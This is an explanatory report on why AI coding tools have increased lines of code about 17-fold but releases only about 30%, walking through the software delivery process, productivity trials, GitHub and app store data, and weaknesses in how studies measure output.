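# Why more AI-written code has not meant proportionally more software shipped

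## What has to happen before written code becomes shipped software?

AI coding tools, which write or change source code for developers, have increased the amount of code produced far more than the amount of software that reaches users. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the dominant site for storing and sharing code. It estimated that developers who adopted every kind of tool then available changed about 17 times as many lines of code as they would have without AI, but published only about 30% more releases, which are numbered versions that other people can install.

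### From a request to a feature in use

Suppose a user of an open-source recipe app asks for a button that turns a recipe into a shopping list. The request goes into an issue tracker, the list of tasks and bugs that a project keeps alongside its code. Before anyone writes code, someone has to decide whether the app should have the button and what it should do, such as whether two recipes that both need onions produce one entry or two. In a volunteer project, the maintainers, who have authority over the code, usually decide this in the comments under the issue, while in a company a product manager typically works it out with designers and engineers. If the request is unclear, they ask the user to explain it. If their decision is unclear, the problem often surfaces much later, when someone reading the finished code asks what the button is for.

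A developer then takes the issue and opens a branch, a separate version of the code where changes do not affect the one everyone shares. The developer writes the feature there, tries it out, and saves the work in commits, which are sets of changes with descriptions. GitHub recommends that each commit hold one complete change, so that the team can later undo it without losing anything else. Mistakes do little harm at this stage because they have not reached the shared code.

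When the feature seems ready, the developer opens a pull request, a proposal to add the branch to the shared code, or main branch. Other developers read the changes and comment on them. They may ask for a small correction, or they may reject the whole approach, and each new round of fixes needs another look. Automated tests usually run at the same time. These are small programs that exercise the app and compare the result with what it ought to be, and a failure sends the work back too, whether the new button is faulty or has broken something old. (Sometimes the test itself is at fault, and somebody has to find that out.)

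Many projects don't allow a change to be merged into the main branch until enough reviewers have approved it and the tests pass. Some also require the change's branch to be up to date with everyone else's work, a condition listed in GitHub's *About pull request merges*. If another developer has meanwhile edited the same lines, the two versions conflict and someone must reconcile them. The maintainers can also close the pull request without merging it.

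After the merge, the shopping list is in the main branch, but ordinary users still do not have it. A maintainer has to choose a point in the project's history, attach a version number, and package the code with notes on what has changed. Only people with write permission can do this, according to GitHub's *About releases*. A serious fault found at this stage can delay every other change in the same version.

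The new version then has to be deployed, or put where it will run. For a phone app, this means submitting it to an app store, which may reject it. For a website, engineers install the new code on the company's servers, and if it misbehaves they return to the old version or rush out a repair. Harvey, in *DORA’s software delivery performance metrics*, treats the share of deployments that need such a rollback or urgent repair as one of five basic measures of a team's performance (DORA is a long-running research programme on how organisations deliver software). Finally, users have to install the update, notice the new feature and want to use it.

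How much each step matters varies a great deal. A hobbyist working alone may have no reviewer and few tests, and can release at any time. In companies, by contrast, many teams are limited by requirements, design decisions, review, testing, deployment and coordination, argues Jellyfish, which sells analysis of engineering data. It says faster coding does little for work that is stuck at one of those points.

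### Three generations of coding tools

Autocomplete came first. GitHub (2021) opened a technical preview of Copilot on 29 June 2021. General release followed on 21 June 2022, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *GitHub Copilot 'AI Pair Programmer' Now Generally Available at $10/Month* (2022). Copilot suggested the next lines or a whole function while the developer typed, and the developer accepted or rejected each suggestion. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, many developers also copied code between a chatbot and their editor. Demirer and colleagues do not include chatbots as a separate category because chatbot use spread over too many platforms to track.

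Synchronous agents arrived in early 2025. Copilot's agent mode and Anthropic's Claude Code both appeared that February. The developer describes a task in words. The agent then searches the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the developer watches and approves the changes.

Asynchronous agents work without that supervision. GitHub introduced one on 19 May 2025, and OpenAI's Codex appeared the same month. A developer can assign an issue to GitHub's agent, which works on a machine in the cloud and returns a draft pull request. The distinction between synchronous and asynchronous agents has since blurred because Claude Code and Codex can work either way. Developers who adopted an asynchronous agent also used synchronous agents about five times as much as before, so Demirer and colleagues report the cumulative effect of all the tools up to a given generation.

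They place the tools in the production process as follows.

| Tool | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects and releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | Speeds up the developer | No role | No role | No role | No role |
| Synchronous agent | AI writes, developer checks | AI writes, developer checks | Speeds up the developer | Speeds up the developer | No role |
| Asynchronous agent | AI writes, with little or no checking | AI writes, with little or no checking | AI produces, with little or no checking | AI produces; a person reviews before merging | No role |

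The scheme has no column for specification or deployment, and it treats review as part of the human effort at each stage. It also describes the tools of 2025, and AI has since moved into review. GitHub (2025) initially presented Copilot's code review as something to work through while waiting for a human reviewer. In August 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that the tool could automatically review pull requests opened by other AI agents. A few days later, GitHub announced in *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) that administrators could count the AI's approval towards the number a project requires. If a project turns this setting on, which is off by default, a change could in principle get its required approval before any person has read it.

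### What the usual measures count

Lines of code are easy to count but a poor guide to output. Coding agents tend to write wordier code than people do, so the same shopping-list program might take 50 lines or 200, and a developer who tidies up a program may end with fewer lines than at the start. A few enormous changes can also distort an average. Before adopting agents, the developers in Demirer and colleagues' sample changed about 26,000 lines a week on average, while the median for each tool's adopters was between roughly 1,000 and 1,600. Since nobody types 26,000 lines in a week, bulk imports and machine-generated files presumably make up most of that average. The study caps extreme values to limit their influence.

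How often developers commit depends on habit, and one may commit every ten minutes while another commits once a day. Many teams also "squash" their work at the merge, combining all the commits in a pull request into one. OpenAI does this in its public Codex repository, so Epoch AI, a research group, could treat each commit there as one merged pull request. The unit counted can also vary by tool. Amplifying's *State of the Coding Agent Market* (2026) counts the commits that Replit's agent saves at every prompt, but counts pull requests for Codex, so its total of 214 million units combines quite different things. Demirer and colleagues checked whether AI users had simply begun to split their work into smaller commits, and found that the average number of lines per commit did not fall.

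It matters whether a study counts pull requests opened or pull requests accepted. An asynchronous agent routinely opens one for each task, even if nobody wants the result. Demirer and colleagues' estimates for individual developers use pull requests created. Merges are a stricter measure because they show that a change met the project's conditions. However, a corrected typo and a month's work each count as one merge, and a merge still counts if the team reverses it the next day.

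Resolved issues come closer to measuring work that somebody asked for. Companies record them in task trackers such as Jira and Linear, and Jellyfish links those records to the code on GitHub, according to the conference site AI Engineer. But teams decide how large an issue is, so a team that starts writing smaller tickets will resolve more of them without producing more. Issues can also count as resolved weeks before any user gets the feature, because GitHub automatically closes an issue linked to a pull request by a keyword when the pull request is merged.

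A release can hold one change or a hundred, so a team that puts twice as much into each monthly version still has the same release count. Plenty of software, such as a bank's internal system or a website updated several times a day, has no public releases. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that their data don't cover enterprise and internal-only software. For such systems, deployment frequency is a better measure than release count, although Harvey warns that teams will game it once managers make it a target.

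Releases are also rare. People who later adopted agents averaged nearly six commits a week but only about 0.4 releases. A percentage change can't be calculated from zero, so the study had to drop everyone without a release in the weeks before adoption from its release estimate, which left 2,800 of some 17,000 Claude Code adopters. The 17-fold rise in code and the 30% rise in releases therefore come from partly different groups of people.

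Downloads and ratings are rough measures of demand, because people download apps they never open and many satisfied users never leave a rating. Demirer and colleagues use installations for Google's Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but the number of ratings for Apple's App Store, where they could not observe installations. A new app may also take longer to find users than the three months for which the study follows it.

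### Comparing developers with and without AI

Developers mostly choose whether to use AI, and busy or curious developers may adopt it first. In a simple comparison of users with non-users, differences that existed beforehand would look like effects of the tool. Experiments avoid this problem by randomly assigning access to the tool, but much of the evidence on agents comes from records of ordinary work, where researchers have to construct a comparison group afterwards.

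One way to estimate a tool's effect is a matched event study. Researchers find the week each developer first used the tool and pair that developer with a non-adopter who had been about as active. They follow both through the weeks before and after, then subtract the non-adopter's change from the adopter's. Demirer and colleagues drew their comparison developers from exactly one year earlier, because developers who showed no sign of AI use in 2025 might have been using it privately.

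The design assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the tool, the coding activity of adopter and partner would have continued to follow the same trend. Similar trends in the weeks before adoption make this assumption more credible, but no data can confirm it for the weeks after. It would fail if people tended to pick up new tools just as they began a big project. To gauge this bias, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a packaging tool with no AI in it, and found commits still up by about 23% five to seven months after adoption. They treat this as an upper limit on the bias because Docker may itself make developers faster. Using partners from the previous year also requires assuming that nothing apart from the tool changed coding activity between the two years.

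Such a study averages developers' percentage gains, which can differ from the percentage gain in their total output. Demirer and colleagues give the example of one developer who goes from 1 commit a week to 2, and another who goes from 100 to 110. The average of their percentage gains is 55%, but their combined commits rise by 11%, from 101 to 112. (The paper gives the second figure as 5%, apparently because it divides the average gain in commits by the pair's total.) Since the less active developers in the sample gained most in percentage terms, the estimates describe the typical adopter better than they describe total output.

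The other design, staggered difference-in-differences, compares groups that start at different times. MIT Sloan describes a company that gave its developers Copilot over two months, with some teams starting up to six weeks before others. Suppose team A gets a tool in March and team B in May. Between February and April, A goes from 20 resolved issues a month to 26, while B, still without the tool, goes from 30 to 32. B's increase of two estimates how much A would have improved without the tool, so the estimated effect is 6 − 2 = 4 issues a month. With many teams and starting dates, researchers repeat this comparison and average the results. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) applies the method to open-source projects that adopted coding agents, with matched projects as controls.

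This method also requires parallel trends, now between groups that start early and groups that start late. The assumption fails if managers give the tool first to teams whose output was already climbing. The method also assumes that one team's tool doesn't affect teams still without it, which isn't a safe assumption in software. If engineers without the tool review code from a team that has it, the extra pull requests will slow them down and make the tool look better than it is. Older versions of the method also used early starters as a comparison group for late ones. If the tool's effect is still growing, as it may well be while the underlying models improve, the early starters' output keeps changing because of the tool, and the estimate can come out too low.

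## How much faster do individual developers work with AI?

The simplest explanation for the gap is that AI speeds developers up much less than the volume of their code suggests. If a developer writes five times as many lines but finishes only a fifth more tasks, reviewers and testers can delay only those extra tasks. Randomised trials are the best way to check this, but nearly all of them tested tools that developers have since replaced.

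### Trials of autocomplete

*Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) recounts the best-known early experiment, in which developers hired through Upwork, a freelancing site, all wrote the same small web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot finished 56% faster. The 95% confidence interval, the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 21% to 89%. The task was artificial and didn't require developers to understand an existing program or agree on a design with colleagues.

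Gains were smaller in ordinary jobs. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues) pooled three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers with an AI assistant completed about 26% more tasks, but that estimate is less certain than the number of participants suggests. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) reports that an earlier analysis by the same team estimated that weekly pull requests rose 12.9–21.8% at Microsoft and 7.5–8.7% at Accenture. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) lists that earlier analysis among the experiments that found no statistically significant change. MIT Sloan reports that less experienced developers took up the assistant more often and gained more from it.

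### METR's 2025 trial

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied developers at the other end of the experience range. Its 16 open-source developers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, according to the abstract reproduced in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. They described 246 real tasks from those projects before each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used Cursor, a code editor with AI built in, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. The trial ran from February to June 2025.

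The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). Afterwards, the developers still believed that AI had saved them about 20% of their time.

Developers working with AI spent less time writing code, looking things up and testing, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Cursor makes developers less effective*. But writing prompts, waiting for the AI and reading its output took more time than they saved. The trial doesn't establish why they misjudged their speed, though they may have remembered the quick coding and discounted the waiting. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, and as a group they probably knew their projects too well for AI to tell them much. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect on newcomers to a project, and even weaker evidence of the effect of later models.

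The same trial shows that developers can write more code while completing tasks more slowly. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, compared the lines of code that 10 of the developers added in tasks with and without AI. With AI, they added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines per task, with a rough central estimate of 1.83. The developers had described the tasks beforehand, so they could not have picked bigger ones when they had AI. If the central estimates hold for the whole group, lines per hour rose by about half (1.83 ÷ 1.19 ≈ 1.54) while tasks per hour fell by about 16%.

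### Why the follow-up gave no clean answer

METR began a second trial in August 2025, using newer tools, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new recruits. They worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 repositories. METR (2026) estimates that the returning developers took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. By the central estimates, the returning developers worked about 1.22 times as fast with AI and the new recruits about 1.04 times as fast, but both intervals include zero effect.

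METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger, because the developers and tasks that would have gained most from AI were missing from the study. More developers than before declined to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI. A cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably put some off too. Of the developers surveyed, 30–50% said they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. Another submitted tasks as asked but completed none of those randomly assigned to be done without AI.

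Agents also made time hard to record. A developer who starts an agent on one task and works on another while waiting has no obvious way to divide that time between the two. Some participants said the quality of their work, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, depended on whether they had AI, so the tasks finished with AI and those finished without it were not quite alike. METR calls its data very weak evidence of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025, but in its *Progress Report* (2026) it still interprets the new results as a sign that recent models bring "material acceleration".

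### Agents in everyday work

Studies that use records of ordinary work don't have to persuade people to give up AI, but their comparisons are less reliable. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied organisations that used Cursor as its agent became the default way to generate code. They merged 39% more pull requests afterwards, according to a summary by Plushcap. *University of Chicago Study Reveals AI Agents Boost Developer Output by 39%* reports no substantial rise in reversed merges or later bug fixes, so the extra merges don't seem to have been mostly bad. However, *Cursor Enterprise Case Studies* points out that the data came from Cursor itself and covered only 15 weeks after the change.

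Sarkar also found that experienced developers accepted more of the agent's code. RDEL's *What skills become most valuable when developers work with AI agents* reports that they were more likely to ask for a plan before asking for code, and that people who planned first had higher acceptance rates. Acceptance rates don't measure how much work developers finish, so this result doesn't necessarily contradict the autocomplete finding that beginners gained more.

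The most detailed 2026 evidence comes from Microsoft. Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed engineers who, in the week of 5 January 2026, were using Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI, agents that developers direct by typing commands. They used the records of engineers who never used either tool to model how many pull requests the adopters would have merged without them. Through late April, adopters merged 24% more than the model predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%). When the researchers repeated the analysis as if the rollout had happened in October 2025, they found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero. This makes it less likely that adopters' output was already growing faster than other engineers' before the rollout.

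The gain was about 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a difference that chance could explain. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025), a study of open-source projects that adopted Cursor, found a gain only in the first two months. Murphy-Hill and colleagues suggest that newer tools may explain why the results differ. Alternatively, the average for open-source projects may have fallen as less enthusiastic users took up the tool.

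The 24% figure may underestimate how much faster the engineers worked. They already had Copilot's autocomplete, chat and editor-based agent, so the study measures only what the new agents added. Earlier tools also mattered in open source, where Agarwal and colleagues found that commits rose by 36% and lines by 77% in projects new to AI, but neither changed significantly where developers already used AI editors. The study also counted pull requests only after they had been reviewed and merged, so review may have offset some of the engineers' extra speed.

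Other features of the study could make 24% too high. Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and anyone who splits the same work into smaller pull requests will merge more of them. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub and sells AI tools. In a separate comparison with their own weeks without an agent, engineers merged 15% more pull requests in weeks when they used one on three days and 50% more in weeks when they used one on at least five. But engineers may use agents more in weeks when their tasks are easier, so the researchers do not treat this pattern as proof that the agents caused the increase.

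### Why code, speed and finished work diverge

People report much larger gains than these studies found. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. The median reported gain in the value of their work was smaller, at 1.4 to 2 times depending on the wording of the question. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. The researchers were able to inspect public work by two of the people who claimed at least a tenfold gain in value, and were confident that both claims were too high. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so AI enthusiasts may be overrepresented.

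Some of the difference between speed and value would remain even if everyone answered accurately, because people change what they work on. METR (2026) gives the example of an engineer who writes documents and pull requests. Before AI, a document takes one hour and a pull request takes five. The engineer spends half of an eight-hour day on each, producing four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI cuts the time for a pull request to one hour but doesn't speed up documents. If the engineer still splits the day evenly, they now produce four of each.

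The engineer now produces five times as many pull requests but is not five times as productive. The old day's work would now take 4.8 hours instead of eight, so the engineer does it 1.67 times as fast. The new day's work would have taken 24 hours without AI, so the engineer does it three times as fast. To compare the value of the two days, METR multiplies the number of documents by the number of pull requests and takes the square root. Under this formula, each extra pull request adds less value than the last unless documents increase too, and the new day is worth 2.24 times as much as the old one. An engineer who reports working three times as fast is right about the new tasks, but would not have spent 24 hours on them before.

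METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for work that people do only because AI has made it easy, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that a simple chart would have covered. These tasks inflate estimates of AI's speedup that are based on records of what agents produce. METR (2026) analysed 5,305 Claude Code sessions from seven of its staff, using an AI model to estimate how long the work would have taken by hand. The estimates were 1.5 to 13 times as long, depending on the person. But when one staff member reviewed eight pull requests, they found that they would not have done about three and a half of them without AI. METR therefore treats its figures as a soft upper limit on the real gain, as does Epoch AI with its own estimates of time saved using OpenAI's Codex.

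Longer code and extra tasks that developers would not have done by hand can together account for a very large rise in code volume. Suppose a developer used to finish 10 tasks a month with 100 lines each, and now writes 4,000 lines a month instead of 1,000. At Kwa's central estimate of 1.83 times as many lines per task, 4,000 lines is about 22 tasks. If the share of extras is the same as in those eight pull requests, about 12 of the 22 are tasks that the developer would have done by hand. The developer then writes four times as much code but finishes only about a fifth more tasks of that kind, plus some extras of small value. Both ratios come from very small samples, so the example shows only that such a large gap between code volume and useful work is possible.

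### A defensible range

Studies in this field often measure different things. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig and Mailach, 2026) counted 187 separate measures of productivity and related outcomes across the literature, while a typical study used about five. Even among studies with direct data on who used AI, Murphy-Hill and colleagues report increases in merged pull requests ranging from a few per cent to over 60%.

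For the tools of late 2026, a reasonable estimate is that the average developer finishes 1.2 to 2 times as many worthwhile tasks in the same working time. The lower end matches the gains of the returning developers in METR's follow-up, which the trial probably understated, and those of the Microsoft engineers, who already had older AI tools. The upper end matches the highest of the survey's median estimates of value. People tend to overrate their gains, but models have also improved since the survey. The upper end is less certain because none of these studies covers the second half of 2026, and the true average could already be above 2. The effect on individual tasks varies far more, from tenfold time savings to time wasted on an agent that fails.

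Even a doubling of speed is far smaller than the 17-fold rise in lines of code that Demirer and colleagues estimated, so most of the extra code was probably not extra finished work that review or testing could then delay. But the smaller gain in real speed may not explain the whole gap, because any speedup above the middle of the range would still exceed the 30% rise in releases.

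## How much more software is released, and is it used?

If AI lets developers do worthwhile work 1.2 to 2 times as fast, a 30% rise in releases could mean that most of the gain reaches users or that most of it does not. So it matters how reliable the 30% figure is and whose releases it counts. App stores offer a second test because they include first-time publishers and show how many users the new programs get.

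### The estimates for each kind of tool

Demirer and colleagues combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's internal data on who subscribed to Copilot and when they used its agents. For other companies' tools, they inferred start dates from public projects. They used the date of a developer's first commit of a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent, for Claude Code, and the date of the first pull request from a branch whose name began with "codex/" for Codex. They matched each adopter with a developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier, or in the same week if the start date came from Microsoft's records. From those candidates, they chose the one whose number of commits over the preceding 11 weeks was closest to the adopter's.

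Although adopters and partners were matched on commits, the median Claude Code adopter changed about 1,600 lines a week before adoption and the median partner fewer than 500. The method compares each person with their own earlier average, so this difference need not distort the result, and the two groups' output had followed similar trends before adoption. The estimates below are for weeks 21 to 30 after adoption, when the initial burst of experimentation had died down.

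| Tool | Lines | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects worked on | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Synchronous agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Asynchronous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | No estimate |

The researchers separated the two kinds of agent by splitting the output of people who had adopted an asynchronous one. The bottom row contains commits in the agent's own pull requests. The row above contains everything else those people did, plus the output of people who used only synchronous agents. The bottom row has no releases because an asynchronous agent cannot publish one. But a release can contain the agent's work, and the researchers could not split a release between the rows, so the 20% already includes any extra releases that asynchronous agents made possible.

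The headline figures are sums of these rows. For commits, 36 + 109 + 34 gives 179, which the paper rounds to 180%, and for releases 10 + 20 gives 30%. The lines column adds up to a 1,627% increase, to slightly over 17 times the original amount. The study didn't observe anyone going through all three stages, since the autocomplete users started in 2022 and the agent users in 2025. The paper contains no comparison with developers who didn't use AI, though Eastwood presents the 30% as one in *AI boosts worker productivity*.

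Adding the rows also assumes that every percentage applies to the same starting output. Many of the 2025 adopters probably used autocomplete already, and if so, multiplying makes more sense. Multiplying barely changes the result for releases (1.10 × 1.20 = 1.32), but it puts code volume at about 49 times the original instead of 17.

The often-quoted 741% figure is for synchronous agents. Quartz first attributes it to "the latest AI coding tools" and only later to "conversational assistants", so a reader could easily mistake it for the effect of agents that work alone. The article also describes commits as code submitted for review, which is closer to a pull request.

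### How far to trust the release figure

The release estimate for agents uses only about 14,100 of the roughly 121,000 adoptions in the sample (a person who took up two tools counts twice). The rest are left out because the person had released nothing in the 11 weeks before adopting the tool. This excludes everyone whose first release came after they started using AI, so the estimate could miss a good part of what the tools make possible.

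The 20% rise in releases also depends on how releases are counted. Each week, a developer's count is the number of projects they committed to in the latest 12 weeks that published at least one release that week. Three releases of one project in the same week count once, and a colleague's release counts for everyone who worked on the project. Developers who work on more projects will also have higher counts, even if no project publishes more often. Users of synchronous agents worked on 26% more projects a week, so the rise may come largely from work on more projects, each releasing about as often as before.

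Results also differ sharply by tool. The next table shows the change in commits and releases for each group of adopters, including two groups that adopted non-AI tools. The intervals are calculated from the paper's standard errors, but the paper gives none for the change in releases among adopters of GitHub's asynchronous agent. The commit figures exclude commits in the agents' own pull requests.

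| Tool adopted | People in the release estimate | Commits | Releases | 95% interval for releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot autocomplete | 3,522 | +36% | +10% | 2% to 18% |
| Claude Code | 2,800 | +199% | +29% | 17% to 41% |
| Copilot agent mode | 964 | +43% | +1% | −15% to 17% |
| Codex | 3,033 | +94% | 0% | −8% to 9% |
| GitHub's asynchronous agent | 7,335 | +83% | +38% | Not given |
| Docker (no AI) | 3,566 | +23% | +12% | 3% to 22% |
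| GitHub Pro (no AI) | 273 | +14% | +8% | −22% to 37% |

The paper's main table shows a clear rise in releases for Claude Code and almost none for Copilot's agent mode or Codex. Its appendix adds users of GitHub's asynchronous agent, who make up about half the sample and had the largest rise. Code volume doesn't explain these differences. Codex users changed 793% more lines without publishing more releases, while users of the asynchronous agent changed 640% more lines and published 38% more releases.

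The differences may have more to do with who adopted each tool and when. Codex adoption jumped in June 2025, while GitHub's agent gained most of its users from late summer onwards. Demirer and colleagues suggest that Claude Code, which developers mostly use by typing commands, attracted more sophisticated programmers who would have gained more from any tool. Better models may also have helped. Among the earliest Claude Code adopters, the gain in commits rose sharply after Claude Opus 4.5 came out in late November 2025. Autocomplete's model did not change during the study, and its early adopters showed no such increase.

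The Docker and GitHub Pro rows are placebo tests, which check whether people become more active around the time they take up any new tool. GitHub Pro is a paid plan that had no AI features. Adopters of either one made more commits at first, but the increase faded within about five weeks, whereas the increase with agents lasted the full 30 weeks. Even after subtracting Docker's 23% increase, agents would still raise commits by about 86%, so a rise in coding activity is hard to dispute.

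The same subtraction shrinks the release estimates much more, leaving a rise of about 8% with agents and none with autocomplete. Demirer and colleagues write that the placebo effects are much smaller than the AI effects at every stage, but this is wrong for autocomplete, because Docker adopters had larger increases in files, pull requests and releases than autocomplete adopters did. Docker may really have raised releases, since developers use it to package software to run on other machines. Depending on the tool and on how much of Docker's effect one regards as bias, the rise in releases with agents could be anywhere from under 10% to nearly 40%.

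A separate worry is that agents write wordier code, which would inflate the counts of lines and files. The authors accept that this may happen, but reply that wordiness cannot raise the number of commits, pull requests or releases, and that the gains also shrink at later stages for autocomplete, where the developer accepts or rejects each suggestion. If AI users had started splitting their work into smaller commits or pull requests, those counts would rise and the decline from lines would look smaller than it is. The authors' reply is a good defence of the gap between commits and releases, but the much larger gap between lines and releases may still consist largely of wordiness.

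### Where the largest gaps come from

Averaging individual percentage changes gives great weight to people who had been doing little. With synchronous agents, commits rose by 217% in the least active quarter of adopters and by 62% in the most active quarter. The first group had averaged 0.4 commits a week and the second about 21, so the increases work out to less than one extra commit a week per person in the first group and about 13 in the second.

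The paper's appendix divides developers into tenths by their earlier output. For each tenth, it estimates the change in lines, commits or releases and divides it by the group's earlier average, so busier developers count for more. The rows below come from the middle and top of that range. Developers are ranked separately for each column, so a row does not cover exactly the same people in every column.

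| Earlier output | Lines | Commits | Pull requests | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth tenth | +220% | +91% | +86% | +35% |
| Eighth tenth | +52% | +36% | +36% | +17% |
| Ninth tenth | +14% | +25% | +26% | +10% |
| Most active tenth | −3% | +12% | +9% | −1% |

At the bottom of the activity range, which the table omits, lines of code rose more than 130-fold. Demirer and colleagues say the increase shrinks from code to releases across activity levels, but in the top two tenths lines rose less than pull requests did. The huge gap between code and releases therefore comes mainly from people who had previously written little, and it is smaller among busier developers. In the ninth tenth, pull requests rose by 26% and releases by 10%. Murphy-Hill and colleagues found a similar rise of 24% in merged pull requests among Microsoft's engineers.

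These results also mean that total code on GitHub may have grown far less than 17-fold. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026), published in Science, suggests a much smaller overall effect. Researchers trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it on more than 30 million commits by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29% of Python functions in the United States and that this raised developers' quarterly output of code contributions by 3.6%. The 3.6% figure appears to average over developers who used AI heavily and those who barely used it, so it isn't directly comparable with a gain among adopters.

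The same researchers found that experienced developers benefited most. This could be consistent with the large percentage gains among inactive developers, because a senior engineer who works mostly on private code may rarely commit to a public project.

### New packages and new apps

Platform totals include newcomers, whom the release estimate leaves out. Demirer and colleagues found that merged pull requests and new public projects on GitHub both rose above their earlier trends from about the start of 2025, and that pull requests rose more. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, report that developers sent code to GitHub 80% more often in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, compared with earlier annual growth of about 15%.

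More of this code is also reaching the online registries where programmers publish packages, which are reusable components that others can install. Malo and his co-authors found that after coding agents arrived in February 2025, the number of new packages grew by 23% a year on PyPI, the main registry for Python, and by 123% a year on crates.io, its equivalent for Rust. In the two years before, growth had been 1% and 19%. Growth still accelerated when they screened out throwaway entries by counting only Python packages with a second release within 90 days and Rust packages with more than one version. However, the best-fitting date for the change differs between registries, and spam or changes in registry rules could account for some of the increase.

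Software can be published before it is ready for real work. Between 30 September and 7 October 2026, the developers of the Craft suite, an open-source project, created 12 applications meant to replace products such as Photoshop, Word and AutoCAD. Malo and colleagues counted 11,760 commits and 2.6 million lines of code in 12 days. People downloaded the release files more than 4 million times, although this includes automatic updates. In the project's own plans, the applications' median rating is 50% ready for real work.

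For consumer software, Demirer and colleagues used regular snapshots of Apple's App Store, Google Play and the Chrome Web Store. Stores remove old apps, so a list of today's apps would undercount earlier releases. They also counted new projects on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

| Store | New products a month before agents | New products a month in spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Apple App Store | 30,000–50,000 (2023 to early 2025) | About 100,000 |
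| Google Play | 42,000 (January 2025), after a long decline | About 60,000 |
| Chrome Web Store | About 5,000 (2023) | About 13,000 |
| SourceForge | A few hundred | No acceleration |

The timing of growth on Apple's store most closely matches the arrival of coding agents. Growth in Chrome extensions began in 2024, before agents, perhaps because extensions are simple enough for autocomplete to help. Google's figures are hard to interpret because it removes so many apps. SourceForge's developers may use AI less.

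Later counts also show Apple's boom continuing. *The number of new apps released in the App Store grew 30%* (Sellers, 2026) cites estimates by Sensor Tower, an app analytics firm, of about 600,000 new apps in 2025 and 560,000 in the first half of 2026 alone. Tilley, also using Sensor Tower's data, gives 235,800 for the first quarter of 2026, up 84% on a year earlier. Subtracting that from the first-half total leaves about 324,000 for the second quarter, or 108,000 a month, very close to the academic study's figure. MacStories' *Coding Agents Are Reshaping the App Store* cites a lower estimate of first-quarter growth, 60%, from Appfigures, a rival firm.

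Some of the growth makes up for an earlier slump. Tilley reports that the number of new iOS apps fell by 48% between 2016 and 2024. TechSpot puts the 2016 record at 890,000 and says the store is on course for more than a million in 2026. Developers set the 2016 record without AI, when the market for phone apps was younger and more attractive to them.

The number of new iOS apps rose from around 40,000 a month to 100,000. That is a 2.5-fold increase, slightly less than the 2.8-fold rise in commits that Demirer and his co-authors estimated for individual adopters. On Apple's store, at least, the difficulty of publishing does not seem to have held back the number of new products. The gain seems to disappear later, when the apps have to attract users.

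### Whether anyone uses the new apps

Demirer and colleagues grouped new apps by the month they appeared and added up their use over the next three months. They left out apps from Apple, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, since phones often come with those installed. Between 2024 and 2025, ratings of new iOS apps and downloads of new Android apps were roughly stable, while downloads of new Chrome extensions continued to fall. If the extra apps had attracted extra use, the later groups should have had higher totals.

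A growing share of new apps and browser extensions attracted almost no users. On Apple's store, the share of apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86% during 2025. The share of Chrome extensions with fewer than ten downloads rose from 18% to 31%, and Google Play had a smaller increase in apps that did not pass 100 downloads.

Later data show the same pattern. Mendes (2026), in *App Store added nearly as many new apps in H1 2026*, reports that new iOS releases doubled in the first half of the year while downloads rose by 2%. The download figure appears to cover old apps as well as new ones, so it shows that the overall market barely grew but doesn't show how well the new apps did.

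The researchers conclude from their own data that the extra apps brought consumers little benefit. Total use did not rise, but it would have if the new apps had included hits or a great many niche apps with a few users each. They also consider whether people switched to new apps that suited them better without using more apps overall, but reject this because the share of apps with a modest audience fell.

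More new apps can find an audience even if a smaller share of them do. The share of new iOS apps with at least ten ratings fell from 21% to 14%, but the number of new apps was growing. At the old share, a month with 40,000 new apps would produce 8,400 that reached ten ratings. At the new share, a month with 100,000 would produce 14,000. This is only an illustration, because the study's usage data end before the months with 100,000 new apps. An app may also be worth a lot to its users without ever collecting ten ratings, such as one that helps a 30-member choir organise rehearsals.

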